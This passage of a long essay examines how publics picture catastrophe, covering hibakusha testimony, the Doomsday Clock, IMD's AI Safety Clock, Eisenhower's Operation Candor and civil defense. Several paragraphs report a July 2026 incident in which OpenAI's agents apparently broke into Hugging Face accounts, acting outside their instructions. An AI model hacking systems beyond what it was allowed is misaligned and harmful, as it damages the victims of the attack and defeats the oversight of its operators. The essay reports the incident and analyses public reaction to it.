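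The newsreels alone don't easily explain why the public described roughly what they had shown, because by 1982 Hersey's book had been in print for 36 years and Barnouw's film had been available for twelve. Fiske considers another possibility, that people are bound to sound abstract when a stranger telephones and asks them to imagine nuclear war. Interviews in clinical settings produced more vivid images, but often from therapists, patients and activists who already thought about nuclear war a lot.

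### The last witnesses

Many survivors, known in Japan as hibakusha, kept quiet for years because employers and prospective in-laws shunned people who might fall ill or have sick children. The American psychiatrist Robert Lifton interviewed survivors in Hiroshima in the 1960s and found a lasting imprint of death, guilt at having lived, and a struggle to find meaning. *Prejudice and Health Anxiety about Radiation Exposure from Second-Generation Atomic Bomb Survivors* adds that, in Lifton's account, the fear of radiation extended to survivors' descendants.

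In 1956 survivors' groups formed a national organization, Nihon Hidankyo, which demanded the abolition of nuclear weapons and compensation from the Japanese government. Its members told their stories in schools, at the United Nations and abroad. American television was slow to include them. *24 Hours After Hiroshima*, a review of the National Geographic documentary of the same name, credits the program with including living survivors, which typical American documentaries about Hiroshima had not done. Even so, the program kept to the familiar account, in line with Stimson's argument, that the bombings alone ended the war and saved lives.

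The Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded Nihon Hidankyo the 2024 Peace Prize and credited the hibakusha with helping to create a taboo against the use of nuclear weapons. Testimony may well have strengthened that taboo, but nobody has found a good way to separate its effect from that of deterrence. The survivors have made less progress toward abolition. Their testimony helped inspire the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but neither Japan nor any nuclear-armed state has joined it.

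Japan's health ministry counted about 372,000 recognized survivors at the peak in 1981. By March 2025 there were 99,130, and their average age was 86. Terumi Tanaka, who was 13 when the bomb fell on Nagasaki, gave the Nobel lecture at 92 and warned that within ten years only a handful of survivors might be left to testify. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (2025) reports that a researcher is still finding remains on an island near Hiroshima where mass burials took place, and has dug up about 100 bone fragments since 2018.

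### Whether AI has an anchor

For people who warn of AI catastrophe, the closest equivalent to Hiroshima is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calling it "the first autonomous agent cyberattack", and OpenAI calling it "an important moment for AI safety".

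The damage was small, however. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* that the AI had reached four accounts and that researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. Analysts whom Shah cites put much of the blame on OpenAI for not fully isolating its test. Hersey also gave his readers people to follow, whereas the victim who spoke for Hugging Face was a chief executive whose requests included $100 million worth of computing resources.

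Americans were already pessimistic about AI before July. Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) reports that 80% were at least somewhat concerned about AI in March, and that 55% expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* notes that this was the highest share since the question was first asked in March, and three points higher than in August.

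That rise is poor evidence that the break-in acted as an anchor. The August poll also came after the break-in, and three points is about the margin of error for a survey of 1,277 people. If the change was real, more recent events could explain it. By September, an Anthropic researcher had just resigned over the danger of extinction, and AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The July break-in may have made hacking easier to picture, but people already had plenty of reasons to worry about hackers. The extinction figure can't be compared with the 27% in Jain's survey that spring because the questions differed. CBS News'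 *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a mid-September poll, most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people. Even more worried about people using AI to harm others, although the agents in July had acted on their own.

It is unclear how many people had heard of the break-in. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown, but The Straits Times gives no similar figure for the break-in.

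## The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock is a clock face that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has used since 1947 to show how close humanity is to destroying itself. Midnight stands for the catastrophe. In January 2026 the Bulletin set the Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, closer than at any time in the Cold War. The Clock began as a warning about nuclear weapons alone, but the Bulletin now considers AI as well.

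### A cover design becomes an indicator

In 1947 the Bulletin was changing from a newsletter into a magazine and needed a cover. The editors asked Martyl Langsdorf, a landscape painter whose husband had worked on the Manhattan Project. CNN (2018) recounts that she first considered the letter U, for uranium, but when she listened to the scientists talk, their urgency struck her more than the technology did, so she drew a clock. She sketched it on the back cover of a bound volume of Beethoven's sonatas, according to National Geographic's *The atomic scientists' Doomsday Clock is now 75*.

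The printed cover showed only the upper-left part of the dial, with the hand at seven minutes to midnight. Langsdorf chose seven minutes without any calculation, because "it looked good to my eye", as Open Culture's *The Iconic Design of the Doomsday Clock Was Created 75 Years Ago* (2022) quotes her. Design Observer reports that a designer friend suggested repeating the clock on every issue against a different background color, so at first only the color changed.

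After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's editor, consulted his colleagues and moved the hand to three minutes to midnight. The magazine told Americans that they need not expect bombs within a month or a year but had reason to be "deeply alarmed". From then on readers could compare each position with the last, which made even Langsdorf's seven minutes look like an estimate in hindsight.

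The scientists had hoped to "frighten men into rationality", a phrase of Rabinowitch's quoted in Desdemona Despair's *The story of how the Doomsday Clock began ticking 75 years ago*. Little more than a year after he first moved the hand, Rabinowitch concluded that the fear had backfired. He kept the Clock anyway, and in 1953 he moved the hand a minute closer to midnight.

### Who moves the hand

Rabinowitch decided every move of the Clock until he died in 1973. He read Russian, talked constantly with scientists inside and outside governments, and explained his decisions in the magazine, according to Transcend. The Bulletin's board of directors then took over. A 2008 vote split that board in two, and one half, the Science and Security Board, now sets the Clock, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' page *Science and Security Board*.

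The Science and Security Board consists of specialists in nuclear risk, climate change and what the Bulletin calls disruptive technologies. Its chair is Daniel Holz, a physicist at the University of Chicago. The members meet in June and November, consult a separate Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates, and announce the clock's setting in January. They publish their reasons for the setting but no formula for calculating it.

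The table gives the main settings, with reasons condensed from Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*.

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | Starting position, chosen for its look |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
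| 1984 | 3 minutes | Collapse of US–Soviet dialogue; American plans for missile defense in space |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War; deep cuts in long-range weapons |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korean nuclear test; fears about Iran; climate change, considered for the first time |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Leaders' failure to deal with nuclear war and climate change; misuse of information technology |
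| 2020 | 100 seconds | The same two dangers, made worse by online information warfare |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Mainly the war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Governments' failure to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Rivalry among the major powers; collapsing international cooperation |

The Bulletin has moved the hand 27 times, 19 of them toward midnight. Ten of the moves have come since 2007, and only one of those, in 2010, was away from midnight.

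### Seven minutes to midnight in October 1962

In 1960, Rabinowitch moved the Clock back from two to seven minutes to midnight because the superpowers seemed keen to avoid fighting each other directly. It stayed at seven through the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and he moved it back again, to twelve, in 1963. The Clock's settings therefore suggest that the world grew steadily safer over this period, and they do not reflect the crisis.

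Popular Science's *What the heck is the Doomsday Clock* explains that the Clock's hand moves after periodic deliberation, not in response to day-to-day threats. The Clock appeared on a magazine cover, which could hardly have kept up with the Cuban Missile Crisis anyway, since the public learned of the crisis only about a week before it ended.

Simon Beard, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, suggested to Inverse that the Clock shows how well leaders are responding to global risks, rather than when catastrophe might strike. By that standard the sequence makes sense, because a test ban deserved a move away from midnight even though the two governments had nearly gone to war the year before. But people who look at the Clock usually want to know how likely a war is, and on Beard's reading it doesn't measure that.

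The same thing happened in 2022, when Russia raised the alert level of its nuclear forces after invading Ukraine and the Bulletin did not move the hand until the following January. The Washington Free Beacon's *'Doomsday Clock' Will Remain Unchanged Under Biden* hinted at political bias by pointing out that the hand had last moved back under President Obama. The full list of changes doesn't support this. The largest move away from midnight came under a Republican, George H. W. Bush, and the hand moved closer under Clinton, Obama and Biden.

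### AI as an aid to other dangers

In 2007 the board decided to consider climate change, the life sciences and other emerging technologies alongside nuclear weapons. It included AI among the emerging technologies, without an announcement comparable to the one for climate change. The Bulletin doesn't name AI in its one-paragraph summaries of the clock's settings, even for 2026, but it does in the full statements. By January 2020 the board was worried about AI in weapons and military command systems, and in January 2024, after the release of ChatGPT, it noted that experts disagreed about whether AI threatened human existence.

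In its January 2026 statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists treated AI mostly as something that makes other dangers worse. Its board feared that people would use AI to design germs "to which humans have no effective defenses". It also feared AI "supercharging mis- and disinformation campaigns", which would make it harder for the public to discuss nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

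*Disruptive technologies* (2026), a longer companion paper from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, contains the nuclear part of the argument. The head of US Strategic Command had said that a human would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but AI might be built into the systems that inform it. The board replied that depending too heavily on systems nobody can see inside could be dangerous even if a human always decides. An officer who cannot check why the software reports an attack has little basis for overruling it.

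An AI-designed plague would be an AI catastrophe, but neither text discusses what most worries Geoffrey Hinton and Evan Hubinger, which is that people might lose control of an AI system that then acts against them. That risk needs different remedies, because guidelines for AI in nuclear command would not help if a company lost control of its own model.

People at the Bulletin discuss AI as a danger in itself, but not in the reasons for the clock's setting. The Bulletin's *2025 Annual Report* describes a fundraising evening in November 2025 on AI as an existential risk. The speakers included a Google vice-president and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who sits on the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors. In September 2026 an American interviewer asked Holz about the 10% estimate of human extinction from AI. According to a Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹*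 (2026), he called AI an extremely urgent threat and compared it to the power of the atom. He also welcomed the chance to discuss such risks worldwide, which does not mean he accepted the estimate.

Much of what the magazine publishes about AI still focuses on its connection to nuclear weapons. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that existing AI systems could help cause a war by speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information in a crisis. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026), in *AI for peace*, reported on a Vatican meeting that July where Nobel laureates and religious leaders warned that AI and nuclear weapons together were eroding human control. The participants meant control over decisions such as whether to launch a missile, whereas Hinton is worried about control over the AI.

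The board set the clock for 2026 before the July break-in at Hugging Face. Its next announcement, due in January 2027, will be its first chance to say whether AI systems acting outside their instructions are among its reasons for the setting.

### Objections and the Bulletin's replies

Michael Lemonick, a science journalist, wrote in 2016 that he rolled his eyes at each Clock announcement because the Clock doesn't gauge anything measurable. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists largely agrees, calling the Clock a metaphor and a reminder. Its president, Alexandra Bell, said in Seoul in September 2026 that the Clock assesses present conditions and does not predict the future (*The Bulletin warns of global risks after Miwon Peace Prize win*, The Korea Times, 2026).

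The board can fairly tell anyone who expected a forecast that the Clock is a metaphor, but that answer fits less well with some of its written statements. In 2020 it declared the world's security situation more dangerous than it had ever been, even at the height of the Cold War. This is a factual comparison with a period that includes the Cuban missile crisis. The board may have been right, but when asked for evidence for such claims, it can't just reply that the Clock is a metaphor.

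Lemonick also objected that nuclear war and climate change have completely different timescales, since a nuclear war could start this afternoon while warming builds up over decades. A Bulletin spokesperson told Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* that the Clock "rolls up all these issues" and that the setting is a judgment by experts who work on them every day. Even when experts set it, a single number can't show which danger moved it, so nobody can tell from 85 seconds how much the board worries about AI. Settings from different years are also harder to compare. The spokesperson said that in 2018 things seemed as dangerous as in 1953, but in 1953 Rabinowitch was judging hydrogen bombs, and the 2018 board was also judging carbon emissions and social media.

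The Clock also has little room left to move toward midnight. The directors had the opposite problem in 1991, when they chose seventeen minutes, which put the hand outside the part of the dial that Langsdorf had drawn. The hand moved four minutes after the first Soviet bomb, but only one second after the events of 2024. A critic writing for Common Dreams asked how two years of advancing nuclear plans could have brought the world only a second closer to doomsday. The board had tried to answer this objection in advance by saying that so near to midnight even one second was "an indication of extreme danger". But a reader who sees only the headline will reasonably take one second to mean that little has changed.

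Bell says midnight means "there is nothing left to do", so a group that wants people to act can never announce it. Each bad year has to use up some of the time left before midnight. The board can't fix this without starting again on a new scale or finding reasons to move the hand back.

Repetition may also dull the alarm. In 2021 a New York Times article on the Clock began, "Humanity is 100 seconds away from total annihilation. Again." In *90 Seconds to Midnight*, Berrigan (2023) describes the comments under the video of the 2023 announcement. Many people asked whether they could stop paying their mortgage, or whether this had something to do with Taylor Swift's album *Midnights*. Others were plainly frightened. Online comments are a poor sample of the public, and people joke about things that scare them, so these comments only hint that the warning is losing its effect. UChicago News' *Doomsday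 Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) reports the Bulletin's position that the Clock exists to spur action, not to spread fear.

### Whether it changes minds

There appears to be no published study of whether the Clock changes public opinion. YouGov (2018) asked 4,535 American adults in January what effect that month's move would have on political figures around the world, but their guesses are not evidence that the move affected politicians or the respondents themselves. A more recent study found that people's well-being had declined as the Clock advanced. Discover's *The Doomsday Clock’s Advance Toward Destruction Mirrors a Decline in Our Well-Being* cautions that correlation is not causation. That caution is especially needed here because the hand has moved mostly one way for three decades, so it will correlate with anything else that has steadily got worse.

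The Bulletin's own evidence is about the attention the Clock receives. In its annual report, it says that news outlets around the world cover the Clock and that each announcement brings more newsletter subscribers and social media followers. It also sends material in advance to campaign groups, including the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about AI. The Clock therefore gives editors and campaigners a reason to raise the subject every January, and probably makes people think about it more for a few days.

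The historian Alex Wellerstein told Inverse that the Clock seems to get articles written about it but has never produced public outcry or radical change.

The Clock's effect on public opinion would be fairly easy to study, because the Bulletin announces the setting on a known date and a pollster could survey people the week before and the week after.

### IMD's AI Safety Clock

IMD, a Swiss business school, launched a clock for AI alone in September 2024. Midnight is the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence" could do significant harm. IMD's *AI Safety Clock* defines such intelligence as a highly capable system that operates without human oversight and can act in the physical world. This definition is much closer to the danger Hinton describes than the Bulletin's statements are.

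IMD started its clock at 29 minutes to midnight. By September 2025 it was at 20, after a jump of four minutes that IMD (2025) called the largest so far. On March 16, 2026, IMD (2026) moved it to 18, and it was still there in early September. IMD's researchers judge how well AI reasons, how independently it works, and how far it can act on the world, for example through robots, infrastructure or weapons. They also consider regulation, which could move the clock back. A dashboard tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and experts add their opinions.

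IMD's method, which draws on thousands of feeds, sounds more like measurement than the Bulletin's procedure does. But readers can't check the result, because the dashboard is proprietary and IMD's description doesn't explain how the dashboard's contents are converted into minutes. IMD says it isn't predicting anything, and compares predicting uncontrolled AI to betting on a lottery that may not have a ticket.

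IMD's clock covers only AI, so IMD doesn't have to combine AI and climate change in a single setting. But its scale has the same defect as the Bulletin's. The hand moved eleven minutes in the first eighteen months, and at that rate it would reach midnight in the second half of 2028. Unless IMD expects a catastrophe by then, it will have to slow the hand well before that date. Some of the reasons for the March move were ordinary business news, such as Microsoft, Google and GitHub releasing tools for managing AI agents. Yet by early September, almost two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, IMD had not moved the hand in response to it.

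IMD says it wants "to raise awareness, not alarm", although it chose a countdown to midnight as the way to do it.

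## Operation Candor, Atoms for Peace and civil defense

A president who tells the public that a few hundred bombs could ruin the country will be asked what he plans to do about it, whereas the Bulletin can warn that catastrophe is near and leave the response to others. In 1953 Dwight Eisenhower's administration spent months drafting a frank speech about nuclear war and ended up with a hopeful one about nuclear power. Officials responsible for civil defense, the government measures meant to help civilians survive an attack, faced a similar problem for the next thirty years. They needed people to be frightened enough to prepare, but people who pictured an attack clearly might decide that preparing was pointless, or that the weapons were the problem.

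### The Oppenheimer panel's advice

In April 1952, President Truman appointed a disarmament panel chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer. It reported the following January, just before Eisenhower took office. The panel saw no prospect of an arms agreement for the time being. The blogger johnw writes in *An Account of the Report of the State Department's Disarmament Panel* that the main change the panel recommended was less secrecy toward the American public.

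The panel thought American superiority was about to lose much of its value. Ira Chernus's chapter *Candor And Korea* quotes its warning that the Soviet Union would probably one day have "enough" bombs to destroy American civilization, "no matter how many more we ourselves may have". NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021) reports that the panel's estimates of "enough" ranged from 600 to 15,000 bombs. The Soviet Union might reach the lower figure within a few years. The panel thought air defenses would stop one attacker in five at best.

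People who didn't know this could go on believing that a bigger stockpile made them safer. The panel also feared that one government might start a war to strike before the other had enough bombs, and might misjudge when that would be, so it wanted to share the facts with Moscow too. Frankness could also help officials. Chernus notes that the panel considered "freedom of action" the first requirement of American policy, and a public that understood the danger would presumably accept sudden policy changes more readily.

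Oppenheimer (1953) made the argument publicly that July in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, published in Foreign Affairs. Nonproarchive (2024) summarizes his three proposals as candor, closer work with allies, and measures to reduce the danger, including better defenses. Oppenheimer wrote that every responsible group he had talked to candidly came away with "a great sense of anxiety and somberness" if it could look steadily at the facts. *Drafting the Speech that Would Initiate Operation Candor*, a blog post by johnw, quotes this line alongside Eisenhower's complaint that month that his speechwriters were too gloomy.

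### Drafting Operation Candor

Eisenhower's staff called the project Operation Candor. C. D. Jackson, a former magazine publisher who advised the president on psychological warfare, ran it. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Operation Candor Plan to Educate Americans About the Soviet Threat* summarizes the plan of July 22, which called for six fifteen-minute broadcasts and a large advertising campaign. Much of the series would have dealt with communism, including communism inside the United States, and J. Edgar Hoover of the FBI was to take part. At the end, Eisenhower would ask Americans to support civil defense, buy savings bonds and give blood.

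A press report from that August, *Operation Candor*, traced the idea to Eisenhower's belief that people often opposed necessary programs because they didn't know the reasons for them. He thought, for example, that Americans would never have allowed such a hasty demobilization after the Second World War if they had known how strong the Soviet army was. So he expected the truth to win support for policies the government already wanted. This is a sincere reason for telling the truth, but it doesn't help much when the facts don't support a particular policy.

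Wikiwand's *Project Candor* recounts that George Humphrey, the treasury secretary, was afraid of giving people "these grim facts" before the government could tell them concretely how it would build a defense. The name also drew an objection because it implied that the government had been less than candid until then. Eisenhower replied that a free government needs a well-informed public. Lewis Strauss, whom he had just made chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, disliked the idea because he thought details about the stockpile would help the Soviet Union.

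But Eisenhower didn't like the drafts either. According to the blogger johnw, he complained that they contained only a mortal Soviet attack followed by a mortal American counterattack, "bang-bang, no hope, no way out at the end", and he didn't want to "scare the country to death". The blogger asks whether the gloom came from the drafts or from the situation. It surely came from the situation, since no rewriting by Jackson could supply a defense that would stop the bombers.

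In the August 24 version of *Draft Presidential Speech on Atomic Energy* (1953), Eisenhower would have told television viewers that "undue secrecy must be thrown overboard" and that the Soviet Union probably had hundreds of bombs and could have more than a thousand in a few years. A few pages later, the writers left blanks for the facts the speech was meant to announce: the power of the largest American bomb, the area it would destroy if it fell on Washington or St. Louis, and the number of casualties.

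On August 12 the Soviet Union tested a much more powerful bomb, which it described as a hydrogen bomb. A newspaper column, also titled *Operation Candor*, reported that the test had strengthened the project's advocates and that after "interminable wavering" the administration would tell the country "some of the truth".

On October 2 Jackson told Eisenhower that the speech needed "a tremendous lift for the world". In his memo, the White House's *Briefing memo for Saturday's "Candor" breakfast* (1953), he wrote that this required new proposals that the Soviet Union could accept if it had any wish to coexist. If it accepted, the West must not be seriously worse off. If it refused or stalled, people everywhere had to see that "the moral blame for the armaments race" was Russia's. He asked everyone involved to keep the subject within their small group for the time being, on an "Eyes Only" basis.

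Eisenhower had already thought of a hopeful proposal, in which the nuclear powers would give uranium and other bomb material to an international agency to use for peaceful purposes such as electricity. According to NuclearPolicy101, the plan was strategically attractive because the United States had far more of the material, so it could contribute and stay ahead, while the Soviet Union would be giving up what it needed for a knockout blow. The plan also didn't require inspectors on Soviet soil, which had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan, and people in the White House called it "Baruch by the backdoor". Strauss warned that it wouldn't delay the danger by much if the Soviet Union perfected hydrogen bombs, because these need much less of the material for the same explosive power.

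Eisenhower gave the speech, which became known as Atoms for Peace, to the UN General Assembly on December 8, 1953. The speech kept some of Operation Candor's content. He told the delegates that the American stockpile had many times the explosive power of everything used in the Second World War, and that no superiority in numbers could prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack. But he gave no estimate of how many people would die in an American city, and the broadcasts that were supposed to follow never aired. He said he wanted to hasten the day when people would begin to lose their fear of the atom.

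Five days earlier Eisenhower had ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information while they looked into old allegations about his communist associations.

### Peace offer or psychological strategy

The Eisenhower Library's *Atoms for Peace* presents the speech as the work of a president who "felt a moral imperative to warn" and wanted to turn a scourge into a benefit. Two scholars are much less charitable. Chernus's *Apocalypse Management* argues that how the administration handled the danger kept undermining Americans' sense of security. The historian Kenneth Osgood (2006) treats propaganda, at home and abroad, as central to Eisenhower's Cold War strategy, and titles his chapter on the campaign "Spinning the friendly atom". On this reading, Atoms for Peace drew attention to reactors and medicine while the US arsenal grew from roughly 1,000 nuclear weapons in 1953 to about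 20,000 when Eisenhower left office.

Jackson's memo is strong evidence that psychological strategy shaped the speech, but it doesn't show that the offer was a sham. He wanted a proposal that Moscow could accept, although someone who only hoped to embarrass Moscow would have wanted that too, because a government isn't blamed for rejecting an absurd offer. The Eisenhower Foundation describes a 1955 letter in which he was still telling a Washington Post writer that future generations might trace the peaceful use of atomic energy to this proposal. He may have believed it, but a psychological strategist's letter to a journalist isn't the best evidence of his private opinions.

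Within three weeks of Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech, a "major rhubarb" broke out between Robert Bowie of the State Department and Frank Nash of the Defense Department, according to a memo in the State Department's published records. Bowie thought the president had committed the United States to discussing atomic disarmament separately from other weapons, and Nash disagreed. An administration with a worked-out plan for arms control would have settled this beforehand. Eisenhower seems to have hoped the idea might produce results, and to have given the speech before anyone had decided what those results should be.

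The growth of the arsenal doesn't show that the campaign distracted people from it. Truman had already ordered the factories that made that growth possible, and they would have kept producing regardless of what Eisenhower said at the United Nations. Showing distraction would require knowing how much people would have worried about the stockpile without the campaign. The Science History Institute's *Atoms for Peace* calls the program "neither wholly utopian nor baldly pragmatic", which seems about right for the motives.

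Atoms for Peace also risked spreading the means to make nuclear weapons. When American and Soviet officials discussed the plan in March 1954, the Soviets asked how spreading reactors would limit nuclear weapons, given that reactors make plutonium. NuclearPolicy101 concedes that they had a point. At a 1955 Geneva conference, which the United States had proposed to promote the program, French scientists explained how to extract plutonium from used fuel. Such exchanges later helped India, Pakistan and others work toward weapons. The speech's lasting achievement is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened in 1957 but never became the bank for bomb material that Eisenhower had proposed.

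### Panic, Bert the Turtle and Operation Alert

The August draft contained what it called "a most hopeful word". Eisenhower would have said that a prepared people would suffer "not over half the casualties" of an unprepared one, and that training, the most vital part of civil defense, cost next to nothing. He would have added that this was the only thing all the experts agreed on, but the draft gives no source.

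The Federal Civil Defense Administration, which was in charge of that training, worried about panic at least as much as about bombs. That same month its head, Val Peterson, published an article in Collier's magazine titled "Panic: The Ultimate Weapon?" He feared that people who fled blindly would block roads, trample each other and stop the factories, and so do more damage than the explosion. Fear could also weaken deterrence, because the Soviet Union might doubt that the US government would retaliate if Americans were too terrified to risk a war. The agency's remedy was to give families drills to practice and cupboards to stock, which in theory would keep their fear ordinary and manageable.

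Sociologists who studied real disasters in the 1950s, such as E. L. Quarantelli, found that panic was rare and that survivors mostly looked for their relatives and dug out their neighbors. None of those disasters resembled a nuclear attack, so Peterson could have been right that people would panic in one, but he was basing a national program on a reaction that hardly anyone had observed.

The best-known product of the program is *Duck and Cover*, a nine-minute film for schoolchildren that the agency released in January 1952. A cartoon turtle called Bert withdraws into his shell when a monkey dangles a firecracker over him, and then real children practice dropping under their desks or against a wall when they see a flash. Later audiences were somewhat unfair to laugh at the film, because flying glass was a serious danger to a child a few miles from a Hiroshima-sized bomb, and the flash arrives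 before the blast. When a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, a teacher ordered her class under their desks. She was badly cut when the windows blew in, but the children were unhurt. The film became outdated mainly because the United States tested a hydrogen bomb ten months after its release.

From 1954 the government also held a yearly national drill, Operation Alert, in which sirens sounded, the public took shelter, and officials estimated the casualties of a hypothetical attack. In 1955 Eisenhower and thousands of federal employees left Washington for secret sites, and officials put the hypothetical death toll at about eight million. New York State required people to take shelter. Dorothy Day, a founder of the Catholic Worker movement, and some two dozen other pacifists sat outside New York's City Hall instead, saying they would not obey an order "to pretend".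 The police arrested them, and the judge who set their bail blamed them for the drill's hypothetical deaths in New York.

For several years the refusals stayed small. In 1960 two young mothers, Mary Sharmat and Janice Smith, organized a larger one, and about 500 people, many with children and toys, stood in the same park while the sirens sounded. The police arrested only some of them. A bigger crowd came in 1961, and the government never held the drill again. The protests may not have been the only reason, because missiles had made it much harder to evacuate a city before an attack. Still, the drill gave ordinary people a particular day on which they could refuse to cooperate, which is hard to arrange for a policy as remote as deterrence.

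### Kennedy's shelters

After the 1954 Bravo test, an American hydrogen bomb explosion that spread heavy fallout, civil defense advice shifted from hiding under desks to using shelters. On July 25, 1961, during a confrontation with the Soviet Union over Berlin, President Kennedy told Americans on television that families outside the blast and fire could survive if they had warning and a shelter. He asked Congress for $207 million, mostly to find and stock shelter space in existing buildings. In September, Life magazine printed plans for home shelters with a letter from Kennedy, and claimed that 97 out of 100 people could be saved.

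For a few weeks Americans talked about little besides shelters, but not in the way the government wanted. A Jesuit priest, L. C. McHugh, argued in the magazine America that a man could rightly use force to keep his neighbors out of the family shelter. Newspapers found householders who had bought guns to do so. By the end of the year the administration was playing down private shelters in favor of public ones.

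Few people built home shelters. A common estimate is 200,000 by 1965, or about one for every 280 households. A good shelter was expensive, tenants had nowhere to put one, and the Berlin crisis passed. The appeal to build shelters may also have discouraged people, because it asked them to imagine spending two weeks underground with their children and then coming out. Many seem to have decided that they would rather not think about it.

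### Protect and Survive

Britain's government understood the risk better and planned to withhold its advice until war looked imminent. During the 1970s it prepared a booklet and a set of short animated films called *Protect and Survive*. Newspapers and a BBC program obtained the material in early 1980, people asked why they couldn't see it, and in May the government put the booklet on sale for 50 pence.

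It told householders to choose a room far from the outside walls and build an inner refuge there by leaning doors against a wall and piling bags of earth or sand on them. They were to whitewash the windows to reflect heat and stay inside for two weeks, with a bucket for a toilet. If someone died, the others were to move the body to another room, cover it and label it. If no instructions came within about five days, they were to bury it outside for the time being.

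Officials had written the advice on surviving an attack for people who already knew that war was coming, but readers in 1980 encountered it in peacetime. To them, the booklet implied that the government thought the advice might be needed, which made it a sort of forecast. It was also much more vivid than any forecast. Americans usually described nuclear war to pollsters in abstract terms, but working out which door to take off its hinges meant picturing the war in one's own hallway. Readers could then compare the door with the bomb. The more ordinary the remedy, the easier it was to see the mismatch and to wonder whether the officials who recommended it were incompetent or dishonest.

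The historian E. P. Thompson drew on all of these reactions in *Protest and Survive*, a pamphlet he published the same year. Michael Howard, a military historian at Oxford, had written to The Times that Britain needed civil defense to make its threat to use nuclear weapons credible. Thompson took this as an admission. He argued that if civil defense existed to make the threat credible, its purpose was to get the public used to the idea of nuclear war. He also argued that the American missiles due to arrive in Britain made the country a more likely target, and that people should protest because they could not be protected.

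Membership of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament rose from a few thousand in 1979 to around 100,000 by the mid-1980s. Campaigners handed around the government's own booklet, *Protect and Survive*, as an argument for their cause, but it can't have been the main reason for the growth, since the missile decision and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan came first. In 1982 the government had to call off a national civil defense exercise, Hard Rock, because so many local councils refused to take part.

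### Enough shovels

American officials soon had the same experience. By late 1981, according to a poll that Overpeck cites, three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years, and Ronald Reagan's appointees tried to calm them by arguing that such a war would be survivable. That autumn Thomas K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told the journalist Robert Scheer, "If there are enough shovels to go around, everyone is going to make it," and explained how to make a shelter by digging a hole and covering it with doors and earth.

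Overpeck also describes a Defense Department film in which a workbench gives plenty of protection from blast and fallout. He draws on the scholar Edward Schiappa, who wrote that governments "domesticate" nuclear war by describing it in household words. Talk of shovels makes nuclear war sound familiar, but it also makes the official sound as if he has never thought about a burning city. Scheer took the title of his book *With Enough Shovels* from the remark, and ABC's 1983 film *The Day After* attacked the idea of a survivable war in front of some 100 million viewers.

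Reagan asked Congress for more than $4 billion over seven years, largely to plan the evacuation of cities in a crisis. Congress gave him much less, and some towns declined to make the plans.

### The case for shelters

Jones was right that dirt protects people from fallout. Its radiation drops roughly tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time, so if it is 1,000 units one hour after the explosion, it will be about 100 after seven hours, 10 after two days and 1 after two weeks. Three feet of packed earth blocks all but about a thousandth of it. Someone beyond the reach of blast and fire who spent those two weeks under that much earth would avoid nearly all of the radiation that might otherwise have killed them. But Jones's claim that everyone would survive was absurd, because digging would not save people caught in the fires.

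Defenders of civil defense argued that it was worthwhile even if it saved only some people. Herman Kahn, the strategist who wrote *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), insisted that a war with 20 million dead was different from one with 80 million, however tasteless the comparison sounded, and that a government able to prevent the larger number had a duty to try. Critics replied that an attacker could cancel the benefit by using more bombs, and that survivors would emerge to find no food or doctors. These are good reasons to doubt the estimates of lives saved, but they don't show that civil defense would save nobody. Switzerland has required shelters in new buildings since the 1960s and now has more shelter places than people. It may have helped that Switzerland had no nuclear weapons, so nobody could suspect it of building shelters to prepare for using them.

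The public was also friendlier to civil defense than the ridicule suggests. *Some Issues in Emergency Management* (Nehnevajsa, 1987) reports a telephone survey of 1,595 Americans that year, in which 76% said civil defense measures save many lives. Respondents weren't simply agreeing with whatever they heard, since 80% disagreed with the opposite claim, that no program makes sense because it couldn't save enough people. The survey also found that 84% rejected the argument that civil defense could provoke a war.

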